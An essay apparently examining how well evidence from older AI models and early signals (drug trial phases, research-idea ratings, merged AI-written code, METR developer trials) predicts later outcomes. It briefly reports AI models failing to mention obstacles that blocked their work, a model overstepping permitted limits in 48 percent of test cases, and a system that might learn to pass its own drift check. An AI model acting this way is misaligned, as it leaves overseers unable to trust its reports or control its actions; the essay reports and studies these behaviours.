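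If strong models from different companies fail on similar cases, a developer's own retired models are less special as a source of evidence. But there is more useful evidence overall, since a hospital that switches suppliers may be able to reuse part of the record it built with the old one. The studies so far cover exam questions, forecasts and short programs, so they don't show that patients' outcomes would be as similar across models.

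Some measures of likeness are also misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported that the errors of forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. But a forecast's error is the difference between the forecast and what happened, and what happened is the same for every model. Suppose that half the events occur, and that two forecasters give unrelated, uninformative probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors will still have a correlation of

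0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 that of the forecasts. So a correlation of 0.77 is not by itself evidence that the models think alike.

Where errors really do overlap, an old result says more about how the new model would do on the same case. But the overlap also makes some of the evidence redundant. The 35 errors each from Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have a correlation of about 0.75. If ten models all had errors that similar and handled the same cases, their combined results would estimate a typical success rate about as precisely as

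10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.75) ≈ 1.3

models with unrelated errors. Testing another similar model on the same patients adds very little, while new patients would add a lot. This affects replays of past cases more than ordinary outcome records, since most patients get advice from only one model.

It also matters why models share errors. *FinGREAT* could not determine whether shared errors came from the training data, the models or ambiguous passages. Ambiguous passages will probably cause errors in the next model too, but a developer could remove errors caused by bad training data in a single release. For software, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs that failed in different ways often had the same underlying fault. Counting only identical failures would therefore understate how much two models have in common.

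### Changes that an average hides

In the best-known example of a model changing, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June. Cacioli cites this result as evidence of how much behaviour can change between versions.

The size of the measured change depended partly on the test. The first version of the study used only prime numbers and reported a fall in accuracy from about 98 percent to 2 percent. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that a model could get full marks on such a test by always answering "prime." They argued that the model's default answer had changed, not its mathematical ability. A later version of the study added composite numbers and found the smaller drop. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent on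 a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, and the June version did hardly better than that.

The change still matters despite the criticism. A model that reads scans might begin to answer "benign" instead of "suspicious" in uncertain cases. Its ability to detect signs of cancer may be the same as before, but its patients' outcomes will be very different. Because this kind of change alters many answers at once, all in the same direction, it can make the old model's record unreliable as evidence about the new one, even if the two models are alike in every other way.

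OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, two months after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. Both took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

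OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, make these omissions much less common. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers saw the new models get stuck in loops or stop before finishing a task, although OpenAI believes some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

An omission like this could matter a great deal when outcomes take years to appear. Someone who had learned that GPT-6 Astra reported missing files might assume the work was complete when GPT-6.2 didn't report any. If the missing file held the results of a safety test, people might not notice until a product failed years later. They couldn't have foreseen the problem from GPT-6 Astra's record or from the new model's better average.

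Behaviour can also improve abruptly. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their permitted limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped those limits in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI modelled the test on a real incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, so it already knew about this kind of failure, and the improvement may be smaller for kinds it hasn't seen. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra's on this test.

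### What old successes and old failures imply

Models' abilities have mostly improved, and quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this progress using the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow by almost half in two months, the recent interval between OpenAI's releases, and about tenfold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10).

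When abilities grow this quickly, a successor can probably do what the retired model could, apart from negative flips, and it may also be able to do things the retired model couldn't. The retired model's record therefore suggests a minimum for the successor's abilities but not a maximum.

For example, suppose an old model solved 20 percent of a set of problems and its successor solves 85 percent, with negative flips on 1 percent. The successor still solves 19 of every 20 problems the old model solved. It also solves about 83 percent of the problems the old model failed (66 of every 80). The old model's successes were a good guide to what the new model could do, but most of its failures did not carry over.

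In a biology trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that those models were of limited use to beginners at the bench, although a trial of that size could have missed a modest benefit. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Those newer models would not necessarily help more, because progress on software tasks may not carry over to work that depends on practical skill.

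If the trial had found a large benefit, we would have learned more about later models. We would expect them to be able to help at least as much, and developers would have reason to act without waiting for another trial. But this expectation covers only what the models can do. A developer might train the next model to refuse such requests, and users would then get less help from a more capable system.

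Old failures are still useful for finding weak points, but they go out of date. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a program that searches for questions a model gets wrong. Over successive Mistral models, the error rate on these questions fell from 81 to 57 percent, and the more advanced models failed in increasingly specialized areas of science. An old record of failures probably contains few cases from those areas, because the earlier models were still failing on more ordinary questions.

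Faults in a product that people already rely on need different treatment. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones affected a system whose versions went back four years, and it would have been reckless to assume that the next release had fixed it. An old failure is a good reason to check the new model for the same fault, but not to believe that the new model lacks a dangerous ability. In any release, a developer can strengthen or weaken habits such as reporting obstacles, so an earlier model's good record doesn't even suggest a minimum for the next one.

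### Systems that learn during use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that current language models do not learn from their conversations with users. Their weights stay the same until the developer issues an update, so testers can examine the same model that people will use. A system that learned continually would change its weights during use, so a later outcome would not belong to any single version. In January 2026, the Initiative said that the leading models did not yet learn this way at scale and thought that such learning was still some way off.

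The Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less often, although nobody has decided that it should. Its original test results would then no longer describe how it behaves.

The problem would be worse for slow outcomes. If a hospital's assistant changed every night, a result that took three years to appear would be about a version 1,095 updates old. Two hospitals that bought the same assistant on the same day might also have quite different systems by then, so researchers could not simply pool their patients. A milder form of this problem already exists because many assistants can remember earlier conversations or look up documents, which can change their advice even though their weights are fixed.

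The Initiative's suggested remedies include detailed logs of what a system has learned and limits on how far it may drift from the version that testers examined. To apply such a limit to outcomes, a developer could save a copy of the system every month, run it on a fixed set of cases, and count how many decisions had changed. The developer would have to keep the system from learning from those cases, or it might learn to pass the test. The limit should also apply to the total change since the original version, because small monthly changes can add up, as they can in a chain of medical devices each judged equivalent to the one before it.

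## How well early signals have predicted later results

Even if successive models differ a lot, early signals may still predict how a new model's work will turn out. There are now published measurements of drugs, research ideas and software at both an earlier and a later stage. Companies test whether a drug is safe before they test whether it works, researchers have rated AI-generated ideas before and after someone tried them, and software projects record what happens to code after they accept it.

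### Phase 1 and phase 2 drug trials

Drug companies usually test a new drug in three phases. ProMarket explains that phase 1 gives the drug to a small group to check that it is safe. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether it helps patients, and phase 3 is a large trial to confirm the result. Phase 1 results arrive years before phase 3 results, so they are a tempting early signal of how good AI is at finding drugs.

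The best-known figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), a Boston Consulting Group study by Jayatunga and colleagues. It examined companies built around AI and found a success rate of 80 to 90 percent in phase 1 but only about 40 percent in phase 2. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney disease research, gives the counts behind these percentages: of 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015, 24 had phase 1 results and 10 had phase 2 results. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review from October 2026, puts the historical phase 1 success rate at 40 to 65 percent.

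| Phase | Successes | Success rate | 95 percent confidence interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5 percent | 68 to 97 percent | 40 to 65 percent |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40 percent | 12 to 74 percent | About 40 percent |

The intervals are exact binomial intervals. For phase 2, the lower limit is the true success rate at which four or more successes in ten would happen 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would happen 2.5 percent of the time.

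The phase 1 interval lies just above the historical range, so the advantage there is probably real if the comparison is fair. The phase 2 interval is too wide to show whether the advantage disappears. Suppose AI raised the phase 2 rate by the same proportion as the phase 1 rate. Taking the middle of the historical phase 1 range, the new phase 2 rate would be

40 × 87.5 ÷ 52.5 ≈ 67 percent

and four or fewer successes in ten would still happen about 8 percent of the time. Estimating the phase 2 rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 drugs.

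The right historical rate for comparison is also uncertain. About half the trials of AI-discovered drugs were in cancer, where drugs fail more often. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79.2 percent of cancer drugs failed phase 2 between 2017 and 2025. If all ten drugs had been for cancer, four successes would have been about twice the usual number, but ten drugs with the usual success rate would still produce at least four successes about 14 percent of the time.

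There is still good reason to expect phase 1 results to be a poor guide to phase 2. Jayatunga and colleagues take the high phase 1 success rate as a sign that AI is good at finding molecules with drug-like properties. But a molecule with those properties can act on a protein that has little to do with the disease, in which case it will be safe but ineffective. BEN-2293, an eczema treatment from BenevolentAI, fits this pattern. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey, a phase 2 trial in 91 adults met its safety goal but missed its goals for itch and inflammation.

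Encouraging phase 2 results can mislead too. The company Recursion tested REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, in a trial where lesions shrank in 50 percent of patients on the high dose and 28 percent of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review from June 2026, attributes the setback to limited efficacy.

### Easier targets and the "AI-discovered" label

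AI companies may have done well in phase 1 partly because they chose easier targets. If other drugs already act safely on a protein, a new drug for the same protein is less likely to cause unexpected harm. Jayatunga and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that at least three of the drugs had new targets, and all three passed. That is weak evidence, because three drugs that each had a 50 percent chance of passing would all pass one time in eight.

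People also disagree about which drugs AI discovered. The study counted new molecules, vaccines, old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and drugs whose target AI had picked. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a review from May 2026, objects that companies are inconsistent about which drugs they label as AI-discovered and that many of the results come from company announcements. But Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reports that AI's supporters cite products such as Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, which was developed with some use of AI, though Moderna doesn't market it as an AI drug. The scientist Peter Coveney told a radio programme that whether AI discovered any of these drugs is "a debatable issue in its own right," according to Scientific Computing World.

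With so few drugs, these choices strongly affect the success rate. Adding two successful drugs to the phase 2 count would raise it from 40 to 50 percent.

It can also be unclear what counts as a failure. Sumitomo and Exscientia's DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to reach human trials, entered phase 1 in January 2020. Its developers dropped it in 2022 despite a good safety record. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, an August 2025 review, notes that companies often stop work on a drug because of competition or business strategy. The decision to drop a drug may therefore reveal little about the AI system that designed it.

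### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

More drugs have entered trials since 2023, but few have finished phase 2. IntuitionLabs describes an analysis presented at a 2026 cancer conference that counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs in human trials, of which sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. These figures show progress rather than success rates, because many of the other drugs are still in testing. The analysis counted fewer completed phase 2 programmes than Jayatunga and colleagues had two years earlier, presumably because the two counts defined an AI drug differently.

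Some recent failures came in early trials. The software company Schrödinger halted a leukaemia drug in August 2025 after two patients in its phase 1 trial died from the treatment. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, failed an early trial in which a blood marker of nerve damage rose instead of falling. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) counts the Verge drug among several prominent setbacks and warns that the phase 1 advantage may not last into later trials.

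At least one drug described as AI-discovered has failed in phase 3. MedCity News (2023) reported that Sumitomo's schizophrenia drug missed its goals, which the company attributed to an unusually strong placebo response. Phase 3 results are still to come for others, including rentosertib and an asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines, whose trials began in December 2025.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, may soon become an arguable exception. In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5 percent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent for an older drug of the same type, according to the trial's lead investigator, Stein Gold, in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib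 in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026). HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that Takeda's application draws on phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 people. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Nimbus Therapeutics used AI to develop zasocitinib, which it later sold to Takeda, but didn't brand it as an AI drug. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some people will probably call it the first approved AI-discovered drug and others will disagree.

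### Which AI methods the drug results describe

A drug that finished phase 1 by the end of 2023 had usually left the design stage at least two years earlier. The 24 phase 1 results therefore mostly concern AI methods from roughly 2015 to 2021. The results provide little evidence about large language models or the diffusion models now used to design many molecules.

Some newer methods have no clinical results. Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to find drugs with AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By mid-2026 the company had raised billions of dollars but had not given a drug to a patient.

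Laboratory tests of the newest methods can also be misleading. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) cites an independent test in which systems that predict how a drug fits into a protein did much better on structures similar to those in their training data. A company that judges a system by its average score could therefore expect too much of it on an unfamiliar protein, where a new method would be most valuable.

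Ten phase 2 results are too few to compare older AI methods with newer ones. If each group produced five of the drugs, and three of the newer group's drugs succeeded but only one of the older group's did, the difference could easily be luck.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether experts can tell from a proposal how well the research will turn out. In an earlier study, experts had rated proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and others by an AI agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a proposal to carry out on a topic they knew, without revealing whether a person or the AI had written it. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 carried out AI ideas.

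The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, rated the papers and the code on much the same scales as before.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
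|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up lower on all of them, and their scores fell significantly more. The final difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the study is good evidence that the first ratings were too favorable to the AI ideas, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

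The ratings were also little help in picking the best ideas within each group. The correlation between ideas' overall ratings before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers first found most exciting tended, if anything, to get lower excitement ratings later. These estimates are rough. With 24 AI ideas, the true value behind the −0.09 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker.

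An early signal can be right on average and still fail to rank individual cases. Reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly, but the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02.

Si and colleagues looked for the reasons in the reviewers' comments. Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed. Reviewers who saw the results noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned earlier. The AI agent also proposed studies that were hard to run. One reviewer had praised a plan to have native speakers judge a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human judges. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones. Excluding those six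 from the analysis didn't change the result.

The study has some weaknesses. Twenty-three of the 66 people who started didn't finish, although only one of them stopped because of the idea itself. Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113), which may have lowered their scores. The later measure is also fairly early, because reviewers judged only a four-page paper. It would take years to learn whether other scientists could replicate the findings or found them useful. Several participants have since developed their projects into papers, so some of that evidence may eventually exist.

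A later paper, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), compares the spread of topics and approaches in AI-generated ideas with that in published papers. The comparison can show whether AI favours certain kinds of ideas, but not whether its ideas work.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a successor when Si and colleagues published these results. A newer model may write more realistic proposals, or only more persuasive ones. If they are only more persuasive, the initial ratings would be even less reliable. Repeating the study would settle this. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the researchers' time, completion bonuses and reviews would cost roughly $120,000, not counting computing.

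### AI-written code after maintainers accept it

In open-source software, programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code. If this early signal of quality is equally reliable for AI and human code, merged AI code should need no more repairs than merged human code. This is Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate, with the code's author in place of the treatment.

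Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code that 182 projects merged between May 2025 and May 2026. They tracked each new line until a programmer or AI agent changed or deleted it, and classified the reason. Overall, AI-written lines changed about as often as human-written ones, with an estimated rate 11 percent higher and a confidence interval from 15 percent lower to 45 percent higher. But corrections were 49 percent more frequent for AI code (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 112 percent).

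The absolute difference was small. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of AI-written lines and 2.7 percent of human-written ones. An automated checker also gave 14 percent more security warnings per line for AI code, and 51 percent more of the most serious kind. So maintainers' approval seems to have been somewhat less reliable for AI code.

Approval is also a weaker signal when nobody reviewed the code. Across projects, each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review was associated with a roughly 6 percent higher rate of later changes to AI code, relative to human code. This is only an association, and all the project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined together explained just 6 percent of the variation between projects.

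Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects, for at least five months each. Programmers changed AI-written lines at a 17 percent lower rate than human-written lines in the same project. The difference came mainly from two products, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, lasted about as long as human code. The sample had too few pull requests from Claude Code and Cursor to draw firm conclusions about either.

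The rates were the same in the first two weeks after merging, but after 90 days the rate for AI code was 35 percent lower. One widely cited industry measure covers only the first two weeks, so it would not have shown this difference.

Code that nobody changes may still have undiscovered faults, so Rahman and colleagues checked why people changed the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the commits (recorded sets of changes) that altered AI code and 32.5 percent of those that altered human code, a difference too small to be clear evidence of hidden faults.

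### Why the software studies disagree

In a second paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared their work with other studies, including those by Xia and Miller, Popescu and colleagues, Kraishan, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

| Study | Follow-up | Later measure | Result for AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | 3 days to 3 weeks | Whether all the added lines were unchanged | Changed sooner than human code, by a small margin |
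| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | Whether the code needed a confirmed fix | 62 percent higher odds of needing one |
| Kraishan | 90 days | Number of follow-up changes to the main file | Fewer for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor; about the same for Codex and Devin |
| Rahman and colleagues | At least 5 months | Time until a line changed | Changed later for Copilot and Codex; no clear difference for Devin |
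| Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | Time until a line changed, and why | Similar overall, but more corrections |

Small decisions about method can produce such disagreements. Rahman and colleagues give an invented example with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. The share of human code that changed is 91 percent if counted by line (10,000 of 10,990 lines) but 1 percent if counted by pull request. In their own data, AI code had a clear advantage only when every pull request counted equally.

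They then analysed the same code in 88 ways. For Copilot and the other supervised products, the size of the effect varied but its direction hardly changed. For Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. When they counted every line as independent evidence, Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. That fell to 3 of 22 when they allowed for the fact that one edit can change thousands of lines in the same project.

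They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. They again found no significant difference in the overall rate of change, but whether AI code needed more corrections depended on how they classified the reasons for changes. So it is uncertain whether maintainers overrate AI code when they approve it.

All these studies begin when maintainers accept the code, so they can't show how well test results predict later faults. Rahman and colleagues tested another early signal, the content of a file when it was merged. Given two AI-edited files, only one of which later changed, a model based on the code picked the changed file in 70 percent of cases. A simpler model, based only on each file's size and how often people had recently changed it, was right in 78 percent. What happens to code evidently depends a lot on where it sits in the project.

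The follow-up is also short for software. Heartbleed went undiscovered for two years, so the code that these studies count as unchanged could easily contain a serious fault of that kind.

### Which models wrote the code

The software studies identify the product that wrote the code, such as Copilot or Devin, but not the model behind it. Companies often switch models within a product, and some products let users choose the model. The dataset that Rahman and colleagues used ends on August 1, 2025, so it contains no code from GPT-5 or its successors.

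This could matter, because the results changed over time within their data. Over the whole period, Devin's code lasted about as long as human code, but among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, the rate of change was 39 percent lower for Devin's code than for human code. A better model could explain this, but so could different projects or tasks, and only 133 of Devin's pull requests fall in the later period. For the supervised products, comparing only code merged in the same project and month removed most of the advantage, although that estimate was very imprecise.

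In a related check, Xia and Miller repeated their analysis of how long code lasts with data from only August 2025 to May 2026. The gap between AI and human code was similar to that in the full period. This is mildly reassuring, but the two periods mostly overlap, and the check didn't cover corrections, where they had found the important difference.

### Direction of the errors

For drugs and research ideas, AI compared more favorably with people or older methods on early measures than on later ones. This may be because AI is especially good at what the early measures reward. Developers can train AI drug systems on data about how molecules behave in the body, but they have much less data on which proteins cause a disease. Language models learn from large amounts of writing and can make a weak idea sound convincing. For software, it is less clear whether later results are worse or better than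 early ones, because one large study found more corrections to AI code and another found that much of it lasted longer.

A funder comparing new proposals could try to correct for the bias by subtracting 1.4 points from the AI ones, since the overall score in Si and colleagues' study fell by 2.0 points for AI ideas and 0.6 for human ideas. But that correction comes from one model and one kind of research. If the next model is better at judging what is practical, the correction will be too large and the funder will reject good ideas. If the model only writes better, the correction will be too small.

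None of these studies measured whether the relation between early and late results held from one known model version to the next. Anyone relying on an early signal for a new model needs to know this. Software offers the quickest way to find out, because code repositories already record when each line was added and changed, and bug fixes accumulate within months. If coding agents also recorded the exact model version with every change, researchers could compare versions without running a new trial. They would need many projects to get precise answers, since a single decision by one project's maintainers can affect thousands of lines.

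## How changes in users, tasks and baselines weaken old evidence

Even if a hospital kept running the same model from 2025 to 2030, the model's 2025 results might be a poor guide to how it would do in 2030. By then, doctors would have learned to use it differently and might give it harder cases, patients without it might get better care, and the hospital's software and rules would have changed. These changes add to any differences between models. METR's two trials of AI coding tools, which began within a year of each other, show how much can change in a short time.

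### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks and compared completion times. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

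Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to unfamiliar code, smaller projects or later AI systems.

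In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, original developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Completion time with AI | 19 percent longer | 18 percent shorter | 4 percent shorter |
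| Confidence interval | 2 to 39 percent longer | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

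An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5 percent of the time on 60 of them and 50 percent on the other 40. The average saving is 23 percent. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure

(60 × 5 + 10 × 50) ÷ 70 ≈ 11 percent

which is half the true figure. Recruiting more developers who behave in the same way would only make the wrong answer more precise.

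METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit for this reason. The blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found a time saving of 6 percent overall, and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD also calculated a saving of about 20 percent by assuming that half the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them more. This was a deliberately generous guess, because nobody knows how long the missing tasks would have taken.

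Evidence from inside an AI company suggests larger gains by mid-2026. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the estimate, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

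The two trials can't show how much of the change came from better models, because the tools, developers, pay and tasks changed too. To separate these effects, METR would have needed a third group in the later trial that used AI tools from early 2025. Studies can also disagree for reasons other than when they were done. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, notes that METR's first trial and Anthropic's study of its own staff used comparable models but reached different results. It attributes the difference to how the studies measured productivity.

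METR is considering other designs. It could pay more for shorter trials, or give every developer the same fixed tasks so that nobody can hold any back. It could also assign each developer to work either only with AI or only without it, but then even more of the developers keenest to use AI would probably refuse to take part.

### Users come to depend on the tool

One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and it had to estimate people's salaries. But together with the refusals to join the trial, the survey suggests that many people would now find it hard to go back to working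 without AI.

Changes in users' skills affect both sides of a comparison between working with and without AI. Suppose a task takes a developer 100 minutes without AI and 90 with it, a saving of 10 percent. Two years later, the developer uses the same tool better and needs only 80 minutes, but is out of practice at working alone and would need 110. A new trial would show a saving of 27 percent. Compared with the original 100 minutes, the saving is 20 percent, and the rest comes from the developer's lost skill at working alone.

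Neither change is certain. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign that developers got faster during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and METR did not measure skill loss in its trials.

### People hand over different tasks

As people trust AI more, they tend to give it harder work, which can make a better model look worse. Suppose an old model succeeded on 90 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, and 10 percent of its tasks were hard. Its successor succeeds on 95 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, but 60 percent of its tasks are hard. The overall success rate therefore falls from 85 to 74 percent.

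| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks it was given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 percent | 40 percent | 85 percent |
| New model | 95 percent | 60 percent | 74 percent |

On the new mix of tasks, the old model would have succeeded 60 percent of the time (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40), so the new model is actually 14 points better. An evaluator can make this correction if the old record includes each task's difficulty and enough hard tasks. If only 10 of its 100 tasks were hard, the old model's 40 percent success rate on hard tasks would be very uncertain.

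People may also do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people used to do from the speedup on the tasks they do now. Suppose a developer used to spend 6 hours a day fixing bugs and 2 hours making charts. AI makes bug fixes 1.2 times as fast and charts 10 times as fast, so the old day's work would take 5.2 hours, a speedup of about 1.5. The developer now spends 5 hours on bugs and 3 on charts. That work would take 36 hours without AI, so the speedup on the new tasks is 4.5.

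Under some simplifying assumptions, METR shows that the increase in the value of the work lies between these two figures. People in its survey similarly reported a median speedup of 3 times but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR (2026) also used transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code to estimate that AI made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real benefit, because people might not have done some of those tasks without AI.

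### The comparison group changes

The benefit of an AI system is the difference between results with it and results without it, so the benefit can shrink even if the system doesn't change. If 70 percent of patients do well with an assistant and 60 percent do well without it, the benefit is 10 points. Suppose a better standard treatment raises these figures to 74 percent with the assistant and 70 percent without it. Patients with the assistant now do better than before, but the assistant's benefit has fallen to 4 points.

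In 2020, for example, researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users from their usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. The political scientist Kevin Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram made its usual feed much more algorithmic in the summer of 2021 to compete with TikTok. When the results appeared in 2023, the version of Instagram that the comparison group had used no longer existed.

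The "without AI" condition in a trial can also change over time. In METR's first trial, developers working without AI could still use search engines, some of which use AI internally. If those search engines improved, developers working without AI in a repeat of the trial would have better tools, even under the same rule.

### Tools and rules change

A language model's results also depend on the software around it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews earlier research on AI and programming, including a trial that found AI sped up tasks by 56 percent and field experiments that found it raised output by 26 percent. The paper argues that all of these studies tested tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents that carry out whole tasks. This is slightly overstated, since Cursor already had an agent in METR's first trial. But more developers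 moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025, and the same model can be much more useful when it can run code and correct its own mistakes.

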